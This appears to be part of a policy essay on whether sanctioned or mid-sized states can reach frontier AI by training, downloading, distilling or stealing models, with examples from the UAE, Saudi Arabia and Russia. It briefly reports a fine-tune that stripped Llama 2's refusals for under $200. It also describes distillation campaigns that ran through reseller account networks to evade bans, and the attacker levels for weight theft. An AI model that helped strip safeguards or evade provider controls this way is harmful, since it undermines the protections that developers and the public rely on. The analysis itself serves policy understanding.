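The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which Abu Dhabi established in 2019, made the more serious attempt. According to tbreak, the university launched its Institute of Foundation Models in May 2025, with offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. It solved the staffing problem by opening offices abroad. Khaleej Times' *K2 Think* (2025) describes a handful of researchers building the institute's first reasoning model in the Silicon Valley office.

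That model started from a Chinese open-weight one. For the second edition, in January 2026, the institute used its own base model and worked with G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, and Cerebras, an American chip maker. *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition* (2026), an article by the state news agency WAM, calls the result fully sovereign, but it also mentions that the training material included questions from Nemotron, a data set published by Nvidia.

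K2 Horizon, a family of six models, followed in September 2026. The largest has 375 billion weights and uses 23 billion at a time. MBZUAI (2026) called the six the largest fully open models in history. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports a launch-day score of 47 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, 30 points above its predecessor. Artificial Analysis later revised the index, and its *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* now gives the model 31, against a median of 18 for open-weight models of similar size.

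It is therefore a good open model and a remarkable improvement in less than a year, but it isn't a frontier model. *K2-Horizon* compares it mainly with other open-weight models and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and reports that the model's main weakness is expert-level scientific reasoning.

It needed only modest computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token, or fragment of text. The largest model processed about 17 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a two-hundredth of Grok 4's total. On the assumptions used earlier, 700 H100-class chips could do this in 100 days, or about 1,900 if they averaged only 15 per cent of their rated speed. Running experiments and generating some 10 trillion tokens of artificial training text would require additional computing.

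A sanctioned state could plausibly rent or smuggle that many chips. It could also copy model designs, as the Abu Dhabi team did when it took the dimensions of three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and the basic layout of two others from a DeepSeek paper. But it could not recruit the way that team did, because a state like Iran can't open an office in Silicon Valley and advertise for staff.

Saudi Arabia started later. Its sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centres and models, and Humain soon announced a joint plan with the American chip maker AMD to invest up to $10 billion. Humain plans largely to host computing power. Its best-known model, ALLaM, focuses on Arabic, and several early versions started from Meta's Llama 2. No Humain model is known to rival the leading American or Chinese ones.

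The Gulf states do have an advantage in construction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) compared the economics of building data centres in different countries and found that speed mattered most. Doubling the price of electricity would cost an American facility less than a one-year delay would. The UAE ranked first, although a war that delayed it by a year and a half would drop it to fourth.

Both countries still need the American government's permission to buy the best chips. In 2024 G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and cut ties with Chinese companies, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it. In November 2025 the American government allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, equivalent to roughly 80,000 H100s. That is a little over half of what the Grok 4 example requires, and two friendly governments needed years of diplomacy to get it.

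### What $500 billion would buy

Leicht has tried to work out what a group of rich democracies would have to spend to build a frontier model without the United States. His answer is about $500 billion over four years, for a coalition that might begin with the European Union, Canada and Australia. He says that he is no expert on chips and that he hopes only to have the right order of magnitude. His main items are these:

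| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters, regions and industries on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

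The staff budget shows how expensive it would be to buy an institution quickly. It covers about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical staff. Leicht would offer each founder hundreds of millions of dollars, because they would be giving up shares in companies that may become enormously valuable. He wants most of the engineers to come from the leading laboratories, and sets aside at least $10 billion just to compensate them for shares they would lose by leaving. Even with this spending, he thinks the project would need about two years to deploy a frontier model.

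Leicht doesn't expect anyone to do it. *Import Imperatives*, an earlier statement of his view, calls middle powers exceedingly unlikely to develop frontier AI. In an interview with Tom Reed (2026), he said that no treasury would happily pay its share, and the interview's summary adds that the price rises by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The United States could also refuse to sell the chips, or block access to the AI agents that now write much of the code. In June 2026 it used export controls to cut off Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading model, and allied countries lost access along with everyone else.

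The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) is more hopeful. It thinks such countries could pool enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years, though they would need much more investment to keep up afterwards. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people such as a Canadian working at Google in California. Canada might be able to recruit her if it paid enough, and Leicht's budget is an attempt to estimate how much that would be.

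National projects costing a few billion dollars are small compared with private American spending on AI. Brookings reports that private investment in American AI reached almost $286 billion in 2025, and that five American technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI.

Leicht's total is about 70 times the value of all the cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers are thought to have stolen. A dictatorship could save on some items, such as the $80 billion for keeping voters content, but it would pay more for chips because it would have to smuggle them. The estimate covers reaching the frontier and staying there. Leicht dismisses the cheaper aim of following a few months behind because it would not protect a country from losing access to the best American models. But a state that has never had legal access to those models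 might be satisfied with being a few months behind.

### Does dictatorship get in the way?

Many people expect authoritarian governments to be bad at this kind of research. Frightened scientists hide failures, and secrecy cuts them off from colleagues who would notice their mistakes. The best scientists leave if they can. The classic example of such losses is Germany's dismissal of Jewish academics in 1933. Hans Bethe lost his post at Tübingen that year, and a decade later he was running the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its atomic bomb.

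AI researchers are unusually free to leave, because their skills are in demand everywhere and the only special equipment they need is a supply of chips. A government can take away their passports, but they would still rather work elsewhere. Secrecy also hinders research in a field where many ideas come from other people's papers. A hidden team can read those papers, but it can't easily ask their authors why something failed to work.

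The best argument on the other side is the Soviet Union, which tested an atomic bomb in 1949 under a security chief who had the power to have the scientists shot. According to David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), officials were preparing a conference in 1949 to denounce modern physics as ideologically unsound. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the bomb project, reportedly warned that rejecting relativity and quantum mechanics would mean giving up the bomb, and the conference never took place. Soviet geneticists had nothing comparable to offer, and the regime had banned their science in August 1948 in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theories.

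The same dictator ruined one science and protected another within a year, so the type of government can't be the whole explanation. Hymans argues that the results of nuclear programmes depend on whether leaders leave the experts alone, which fits this case better. His argument also fits China, whose AI companies compete with one another, publish a lot and employ people who have studied abroad. The Chinese government censors what their models write about Tiananmen Square, but it has left most technical decisions to engineers. The UAE has gone further and let an international staff publish its failed training runs.

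These cases show that dictatorships can do good AI research when they tolerate some freedom inside the laboratory. They give less reason to expect success from a government that keeps its scientists isolated. The Soviet bomb project also had a large pool of excellent physicists to protect. A ruler who starts without such a pool could have too few experts even if he left them entirely alone.

### AI in place of researchers

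The newest version of the shortcut claim is that this shortage will soon stop mattering because AI systems will do the research. AI companies' own figures give this some support. Anthropic says that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it adopted in May 2026, and that by August they were leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

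Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the questions behind two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, a model that can use a computer and work alone for long periods. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results as they would submissions to a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

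The agents showed poor judgement. They began with sensible ideas but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One planned to explore the question for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

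The agents were much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves, including a missing system directory that kept crashing four rented machines. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The investigators also found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results.

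Two studies are a small sample, and the judges knew that a machine had written the papers. The two rejections may also be less reassuring for sceptics than they seem, because a country that copies published designs mostly needs competent engineering, which the agents did well. Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a known measure step by step. But their agents used only a few hundred hours of chip time, and nobody has shown that an agent could manage a run on thousands of chips. Agents also cannot physically replace broken chips in a data centre.

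A poor state could afford the agents themselves. At $3,000 per agent for six days, running a thousand of them all year would cost about $180 million. But the best agents run on American companies' computers, and those companies can refuse a customer. Leicht notes that Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for building rival ones. The state could instead run a downloaded model at home. K2 Horizon's largest model takes up 758 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight H200 chips. The test covered only closed American models, however, so it doesn't show whether a downloadable model of that standard could do the engineering that Claude did.

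The agents would then need chips to run experiments, and these experiments can cost far more than a final training run. More researchers, human or artificial, produce more ideas to test, so a state with a few hundred chips would soon have more experiments than it could run. The companies with the most chips can run the most agents and test the most of their ideas. Staff account for about 13 per cent of Leicht's budget. Even if AI did all their work for free, the coalition would still need about $435 billion, mostly for chips and data centres.

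## Copying, distilling or stealing a model instead of training one

A government that is willing to rely on an existing model can avoid most of that cost. It can download a model that its developer gives away, train its own model on a stronger model's answers, or steal the weights of a private model.

### Running a downloaded model

Downloading an open-weight model costs almost nothing. Running it requires chips with enough memory to hold all the weights at once:

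memory in bytes = number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers often store each weight in two bytes. Users can round the weights to one byte or half a byte, which is called quantisation and usually costs some accuracy. The table applies the sum to two models whose sizes Epoch AI lists, and to a hypothetical larger one:

| Model | Weights | At two bytes | At one byte | At half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
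| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 62 GB | 31 GB | 16 GB |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 470 GB | 235 GB | 118 GB |
| A larger model | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

At half a byte per weight, Gemma fits on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. An H100 has 80 GB, so Qwen3 at two bytes per weight needs six, or in practice a standard server of eight. The extra memory is useful because the chips must also store the text they are processing, which grows with the length of each conversation and the number of users. Qwen3 uses only 22 billion of its weights for any one token. This makes it faster but does not reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may use different weights.

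A state with no data centre can therefore still run a useful model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

Fine-tuning adds little to the cost. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues used it to remove nearly all the refusals from Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, with one graphics processor and less than $200. A state could adapt a model to its own language or military vocabulary in a similar way, though it would need good examples to train on. Fine-tuning is much better at bringing out or redirecting a model's existing abilities than at giving it new ones.

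### How far behind the free models are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better. An open model could pass this test with a lower central score than the best closed model. When the researchers required it to have the higher central score, the lag grew to six months.

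The gap may be longer than six months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the two kinds of test and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the comparison leaves these out.

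The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated company networks, including one that requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI had only a few of these networks, and they had no defenders watching them, so it treats this comparison as weaker evidence.

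CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest current closed American models. This is consistent with AISI's result, because AISI matched GLM-5.2 with older models.

Public benchmarks can hide the lag. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But in October Epoch AI still found the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in hacking.

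All these figures are backward-looking. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes between how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level and how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The second figure is a forecast that depends on the follower's chips and staff or, for a state that only downloads models, on those of the models' developers.

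For some kinds of harm, a lag of half a year hardly matters. When Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix, that code can reveal the flaw, and users stay exposed until they get the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Better models don't help defenders here until users have installed the fixes.

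### If Chinese developers stop releasing weights

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers could stop releasing new ones openly. Epoch AI observed in April that Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases, and that Meta, once the leading advocate of open models, was backing away from openness. Baidu, by contrast, gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek's success as one reason.

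If releases of open Chinese models stopped, a state that had been downloading them would keep its last one, since released copies can't be recalled, but its lag would grow by about a month every month. It could turn to open models from elsewhere, but these have generally been weaker. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 141 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 152 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, although the OpenAI model is eight months older. The state could also ask Beijing for a private copy, but it would then depend on Beijing's goodwill for something it had been getting anonymously and for free.

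Halting the release of open models would do a lot to keep future capabilities from a weak state, but it wouldn't affect the capabilities already available in released models. If those models can already help someone do serious harm, a halt would come too late to prevent it.

### How one model learns from another

Distillation, which needs a model's answers but not its weights, starts with a weaker model, called the student. The copier sends a large number of questions to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the replies. It then trains the student to reproduce them one token at a time. At each step, the training program checks how probable the student made the token that the teacher actually wrote, and adjusts the student's weights to make it more probable. In symbols, the program reduces

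L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and p is the probability the student gave it. This is the same calculation that developers use to train a model on ordinary text. The difference is that the text consists of good answers to well-chosen questions, often with the working shown, so the student needs far less of it.

Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1, a model that works through problems step by step. Training a 32-billion-weight student model on that much text once takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed would need about 530 hours, which costs $800 to $1,600 to rent. The teacher's answers may cost far more. At $25 per million tokens, Anthropic's list price for text from Claude Opus 4.5,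 4 billion tokens would cost $100,000, which a sanctioned state could still easily afford.

It would also need a decent student to begin with. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 model, with these results on a mathematics contest (AIME) and a set of hard science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
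| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The larger students kept most of the teacher's ability on these tests, and the smallest lost more than half. Distilled models may also do worse on tasks that nobody tests. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

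Taking the evidence together, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for several-fold less computing power, though probably not for the tenfold difference between the frontier companies and developers such as MiniMax. Distillation narrows the gap because the teacher's owner has already made the discoveries, but it does not put the copier ahead, since the teacher's answers contain only what it can already do and the owner keeps working while the copier trains. A student can overtake its teacher if its developer goes on to train it by trial and reward, but the developer needs its own chips, training tasks and engineers to do that. The owner can also withhold its best model from the public, so that copiers cannot collect its answers.

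### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Several American laboratories complained about distillation before 2026, but Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distillation in February. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to senators and White House officials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. It accused Alibaba again in September and gave a much larger figure, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

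| Accused company | When Anthropic made the claim | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| Moonshot | February | Over 3.4 million | (same total) |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | (same total) |
| Alibaba, April to June | June | Nearly 29 million | Nearly 25,000 |
| Alibaba, May to July | September | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

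The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping months, so nobody should add them up.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers who run large networks of accounts, in one case more than 20,000 at once, and replace each account that Anthropic bans. It identified the companies from network addresses and from data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Internazionale, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' live conversations, some containing sensitive information, to Claude and trained on the replies.

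American agencies supported the accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) also names StepFun and Z.ai and claims that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

But part of the agencies' account of DeepSeek can't be right as written. They say the company distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after the first versions of V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI gives that model's weights away.

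The accused companies have said little. Fox News received no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax for *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in September. The Chinese government responded after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. According to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the Commerce Ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

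Others question Anthropic's standing to complain. Fortune (2026) points out that the company paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns happened.

Sceptics have better grounds to question how much the copying helped. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company can't put a precise figure on them. The effect must have varied a lot between companies. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may have produced 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as it takes to distill R1. At the same average length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have produced little more than a billion, too few to explain much of its success unless it collected far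 more without Anthropic noticing or relied on other companies' models.

Anthropic also has an interest in the answer because it favours export controls. It argues that Chinese progress is poor evidence against them because much of that progress came from American models. It may be correct, but the account records supporting its argument are private, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

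Iran or North Korea could run a campaign of this kind through the same resellers, but it would be mostly pointless. When a Chinese company distills Claude into its own model and publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them gets some of Claude's abilities without opening an account. A state would have a reason to do its own distilling if the Chinese releases stopped, or if it wanted a narrow skill that the open models lacked.

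### What it takes to steal the weights

Theft is the only one of these shortcuts that could give a weak state the frontier model itself. How hard it is depends on who is attacking and how well the developer has prepared. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues studied this for RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 different kinds of attack and proposed five levels of security, each defined by the strongest attacker that it would probably stop:

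| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional making a modest effort | One person, weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee | Ten people, months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state hacking service on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
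| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, years, up to $1 billion |

RAND thought level 5 was not yet possible for a company connected to the internet, and reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. North Korea's hackers, who have stolen billions of dollars from well-guarded cryptocurrency companies, seem to be at about level 4. To keep them out, a laboratory would therefore need better security than most companies have, though not perfect security.

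Security has improved since then, at least at some laboratories. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection with Claude Opus 4. It said this should stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but did not claim it would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. One measure limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. If a model takes up two terabytes and no more than a megabyte a second can get out, a thief would need 23 days to copy it, and the company might detect the theft in that time.

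Attackers have improved too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used Claude in break-ins and took more than a terabyte from one technology provider. The largest K2 Horizon model is smaller than that, so its size would not keep thieves from copying the weights if nobody limited the traffic. Anthropic also says lone operators now sustain campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. RAND defined its attackers partly by the number of experts they could employ. If AI can do some of those experts' work, a group with a level 3 budget may be able to attempt a level 4 operation. Defenders can use the same models and often get the best ones first, so it isn't clear who has gained more.

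### The thefts and leaks that people know about

The best-documented theft from a frontier laboratory was of files about computing infrastructure, not model weights. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese AI companies, one of which he had founded. The files, which he had permission to read as an insider, described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Google had spent years learning how to build and run clusters that large. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

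Weights have leaked several times, though never, as far as the public knows, from the most advanced closed models:

- In October 2022 somebody broke into the systems of NovelAI, a small American company, and published its image-generating model.
- In March 2023 Meta's LLaMA appeared on the internet about a week after Meta had begun sharing it with approved researchers.
- In January 2024 a model called "Miqu" appeared online. The head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older Mistral model.

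Two of these three leaks began with people who had legitimate access. The leaks did little lasting damage, partly because Meta and Mistral soon released better models themselves.

No government or company has publicly shown that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. The joint American advisory of September 2026 accuses Chinese companies of harvesting models' answers, which is a different offence. A theft could still have happened without the public knowing, because copying weights leaves the originals in place and a company that discovered a theft might not announce it. But the scale of the distillation campaigns suggests that the Chinese companies behind them did not have the weights of Claude's current models, since anyone who had them could produce the same answers privately, without thousands of fraudulent accounts.

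### What a stolen model is worth

A stolen frontier model would be useful almost immediately. If the thief didn't also get the developer's software for running it, they would have to write or adapt their own. After that, nobody could cut off their access or monitor their questions. The thief could also question the model without limit to distill it into smaller models for places with few chips.

Developers don't publish the sizes of their closed models. If such a model had two trillion weights at one byte each, it would fit on a single B300 server, which has about 2.3 terabytes of memory. The 80 servers that a Chinese reseller offered to Russian customers could then run 80 copies, and each copy could handle many requests at once. That capacity would be enough for an intelligence agency, though not for a whole country's businesses.

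The advantage from stealing a released model would not last long. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores slightly more. A state that had stolen GPT-5 on the day of its release would have had about eight months before anyone could download a comparable model for free. Such a theft therefore gains a state roughly the time by which open-weight models trail the leading closed ones. The operation would be difficult, and it would provoke a furious reaction if discovered.

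Stealing a model is worth more when its developer hasn't released it, or won't because it is too dangerous. Theft would also become more valuable if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, because no free model would catch up with the stolen one. Policies that close one route can therefore make another more attractive.

Stolen weights are much less useful for building the next model. They don't include the training data, the code that prepared it or any record of failed experiments. Whoever has the weights can train the model further and improve it in some areas, as Abu Dhabi's researchers did with a Chinese model. Going well beyond it would take nearly everything an ordinary frontier project needs, starting with the chips. The files Ding took would have helped more with this than any single model's weights.

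### If the stolen model can do research

Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of a model that could do AI research itself. But the owner would still have the same model and far more chips to run it on, and Epoch AI thinks this could widen the owner's lead over the thief.

A thief with those 80 servers would have about 1 per cent of the computing power in the Grok 4 example. If the owner had all of it and research speed depended only on computing power, the owner could do a year of the thief's work in less than four days. The real difference would be smaller, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The thief might also find ways to save so much computing power that a small cluster would be enough for some dangerous purpose. But it would have no obvious way to overtake an owner who was looking for the same improvements with a hundred times the computing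 power.

China has enough chips and engineers that a stolen model able to do research might bring it level with the American companies. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore much stronger for China than for North Korea.

Stealing a model would also help a weak state more if the leading countries agreed to halt frontier development, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, because the frontier would no longer be advancing. A thief with a few thousand chips could then work slowly, as North Korea did on its bomb, and every improvement it found would bring it closer to the level where the others had stopped.

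## What Russia, Iran and North Korea have built

Russia, Iran and North Korea all use models that others trained. The countries differ greatly in size and wealth, so it helps to compare them on the same points: which models each has, whose work they build on, what chips they run on and who does the work. Russian companies publish enough for outsiders to answer most of this. Information about Iran comes largely from its officials, while information about North Korea comes from its television, its scientific papers and the people who catch its hackers.

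### Russia's models and where they came from

Russia has two leading AI developers. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, makes GigaChat. Yandex, best known for its search engine, makes YandexGPT and a newer model called Alice AI. The mobile phone operator MTS, the online retailer Wildberries and T-Bank also have models.

Most of these Russian models started out as Chinese ones. Novaya Gazeta Europe, a newspaper run by journalists who left Russia, tested them and concluded that all except GigaChat build on Alibaba's Qwen, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Yandex says in its documentation that it began training Alice AI with the weights of Qwen3-235B instead of random numbers, which cut the training time by about a factor of ten. T-Bank, whose T-Pro 2.0 began as a 32-billion-weight Qwen3, reports a similar saving. The Russia Program's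 *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* puts the saving at up to 90 per cent of the cost of training from scratch.

The Russian companies do more than ordinary fine-tuning. T-Bank took a finished Qwen model and continued its pretraining on Russian web pages, books and code, then trained it to follow instructions. The main gain is better Russian. When Sberbank announced its GigaChat MAX model, its engineers wrote that Qwen was nearly unusable in Russian, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language* (2025).

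Accounts of GigaChat's origins conflict. The Moscow Times wrote that DeepSeek's code formed the basis of GigaChat MAX. The Russia Program cites reports that Sberbank's models are Chinese ones with additional training. Sberbank has since published the weights of two newer models, Ultra-Preview and Lightning. Firstpost's *Russia's uncomfortable advantage in the age of sanctions* describes both as built from scratch.

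These accounts are mostly consistent if Sberbank borrowed DeepSeek's design but trained its own weights. GigaChat's developers have admitted that DeepSeek's V3 inspired the model, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe. The large GigaChat 3 model has 702 billion weights and uses 36 billion at a time, according to its full name, which iva, a LessWrong user, gives in a post about testing it. V3 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion, which is too close to be a coincidence. But the totals differ, and weights only fit a network of the same dimensions, so Sberbank probably didn't just load V3's weights and continue training, although engineers can sometimes enlarge a finished network.

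Russia could have trained such a model. If Sberbank used as much text as DeepSeek did for V3, 14.8 trillion tokens, the final run took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the estimate for Grok 4. On the assumptions used earlier, about 930 H100-class chips could do this in 100 days. The Russia Program says that Russian companies can fine-tune models on small clusters but can't train large ones from scratch. That seems too pessimistic for a model of this size, though it is true of frontier models.

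### How far behind Sberbank says it is

Herman Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, said in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, and that Chinese models were about as far behind American ones. Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* reports that he blamed a shortage of computing power and expected the gap to last. Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, agreed about the difficulties, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026).

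Anton Frolov, who runs Sberbank's work on generative AI, gave the same figures in an October interview with Feshchuk (2026), *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*. He said Russia was about six months behind China and perhaps 12 months behind the best American models. He added that Russia had reached the level AI was at when the year began, which would make the lag about nine months.

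No outside group seems to have measured this gap as carefully as Epoch AI measured the gap between open and closed models. In September 2025, Russian industry leaders said they were about six months behind global competitors, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025). The lag has doubled in a year if they meant American competitors, but has not changed if they meant Chinese ones.

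Release dates offer a rough check on Gref's estimate of six months. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and Sberbank published the weights of its similar model 11 months later, in November 2025. This compares the models' designs rather than their abilities, but it suggests that his estimate is optimistic for Sberbank. It is more believable for a company like Yandex, because a developer that waits for each new Qwen model and then spends a few months training it in Russian will always be a few months behind Alibaba.

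GigaChat looks weaker in direct tests. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that GigaChat, the only model it considered technically Russian, could not solve some fairly basic problems. The bne IntelliNews report on this finding does not describe the problems, and a newspaper in exile may be inclined to judge a Russian state bank's model harshly. GigaChat MAX did better in early 2025, when it scored 80 per cent on mathematics, the same as DeepSeek, although it did badly in other areas.

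Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, conceded that the bank's models would at first be slower than Anthropic's, xAI's or DeepSeek's and not as smart in some areas, according to United24 Media's *Russia says its AI lacks the brains but excels at traditional values*. Konstantin Shatalin, a researcher at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, says that Russian models are not yet a good replacement for American or Chinese ones, Butylin reports in *БРИКС против Кремниевой долины*.

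Paying customers' choices are some of the best evidence of how useful Russian models are, because these customers have work to get done. According to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), Yandex models handled only 54 per cent of the tokens on Yandex's own cloud platform in the first half of 2026, while Alibaba's Qwen handled 21.2 per cent, DeepSeek 13.5 per cent and an open OpenAI model 7.5 per cent. Price and ease of payment explain some of these choices, so the shares don't measure quality alone. Alibaba's real share is probably well above 21 per cent, since Yandex builds its main model on Qwen.

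Russian models do lead on one benchmark, SLAVA, where they took the top six places in January 2026. Its 14,000 questions cover history, politics, geography and national security, and they test whether answers conform to national values as well as whether they are true, according to Vedomosti's *Российские ИИ-модели заняли весь топ-6 в бенчмарке SLAVA* (2026). Alice AI, which ranked first on this measure of Russia's "worldview sovereignty", began as a Chinese model.

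### Russia's chips

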